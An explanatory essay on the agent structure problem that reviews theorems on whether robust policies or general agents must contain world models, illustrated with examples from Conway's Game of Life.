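Excluding tables doesn't leave only agents, though, because a simple class of environments allows simple solutions, however many environments it contains. Altair's own example is a set of mazes without loops. The rule "keep to the left-hand wall" solves them all and takes one line to describe, but it involves no map or planning. Clearing ash might also need only a simple rule of this kind.

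*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, a post from Dovetail's research fellowship, proves a modest result of the kind Altair is looking for. In its setup, the environment grows without end, and a policy's robustness is the rate at which its total success grows with the environment. A lookup table has finitely many rows and a default action for everything else, so in the long run its success grows no faster than that of a policy that always takes the default action.

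The post then considers finite-automaton policies that are more robust than any single default action. Such an automaton can't be equivalent to a lookup table, so at least two of its actions must each be the response to infinitely many inputs. Since it has finitely many internal states, it can do this only by returning to the same states, and it needs a separate loop for each of the two actions. This conclusion about structure follows from behaviour alone, but an automaton that only distinguishes inputs ending in 0 from inputs ending in 1 already has two such loops. The post says the result is far from showing that a policy is an agent.

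### Do general agents contain world models?

Other theorems reach a stronger conclusion under stronger assumptions. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if a system performs nearly as well as possible under a large set of changes to its environment, we can recover an approximate causal model of that environment from the system's policies. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for systems that take a goal as input. Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The theorem assumes that for every goal, the system's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

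The proof treats the system's choices as bets. Suppose pressing a button lights a lamp with probability 0.7. For each number k, we ask the system to choose whether to aim for the lamp lighting at most k times in ten presses or more than k times. If the system always chooses the likelier result, it bets on "more than k" for every k from 0 to 6, and on "at most k" from 7 upwards. The k at which it switches shows roughly how often the lamp lights. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) estimates the probability by subtracting a half from the number of "more than k" bets and dividing by the number of presses, which gives (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65.

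Longer sequences give better estimates. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, Richens and colleagues show that the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07 when n is 101 and 0.007 when n is 10,001. In a deterministic world, every P is 0 or 1, so the error is zero for any n above 1 and δ below 1. Systems that are optimal only for the immediate results of their actions may reveal nothing about these probabilities.

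The proof uses only the system's choices, so it applies equally to a lookup table that makes the same choices. The word "contain" in the title means only that we could work out a world model from those choices. The system needn't have a separate part that predicts anything. The theorem also doesn't show that the system has a goal inside it, because the experimenter supplies the goal. It therefore doesn't settle the agent structure problem.

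Most of its assumptions also fail in Life:

| Assumption about the world or the system | Does it hold in Life? |
|---|---|
| The rule stays the same over time | Yes |
| There are finitely many states | Only on a finite board |
| Every state can lead to every other | No, the empty board leads only to itself |
| The system observes the whole state | No, a pattern responds only to what reaches it |
| The system has at least two actions | Only if we decide what counts as an action |
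| The system can take any of the goals as input | Not for a pattern such as the eater |

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of these assumptions. It extends the theorem to systems that choose at random and to worlds they see only in part, and requires only goals with two alternatives. The paper also notes that if all states look the same to the system, its best policy doesn't depend on the probabilities, so nobody can recover them from its choices.

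Nayebi requires the system to do well only on average over a set of test goals, and also allows random choices. Under these weaker requirements, part of the possible error depends on the average shortfall and doesn't shrink as the sequences get longer. He also shows that to do well in a world it sees only in part, a system needs a memory that separates the situations the tests distinguish. The eater's contexts don't test for such a memory because they never require it to treat one glider differently from another, so we can't infer anything about memory or prediction from its success.

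*World Models in Pieces* reports a proof that no agent can be equally reliable on all possible goals in complex environments, and questions whether any system could satisfy the original assumption. It instead uses specially designed tasks to check which parts of the world an agent models accurately. This aim is more realistic and fits the context definition well, since a pattern is also robust only within particular contexts.

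All these theorems assume that the system succeeds, but a system can have agent-like structure without succeeding. *Unsuccessful agents*, another Dovetail page, argues that a real implementation of a utility-maximising algorithm is still an agent in an environment where it can't achieve anything. In Life, we could seal a computer inside one of Salo and Törmä's rings and give it a model of the board outside, a planner and the goal of clearing that board. While the ring stayed intact, the computer would affect the outside no more than a block in the same place would, so no test of what happens outside could distinguish the two.
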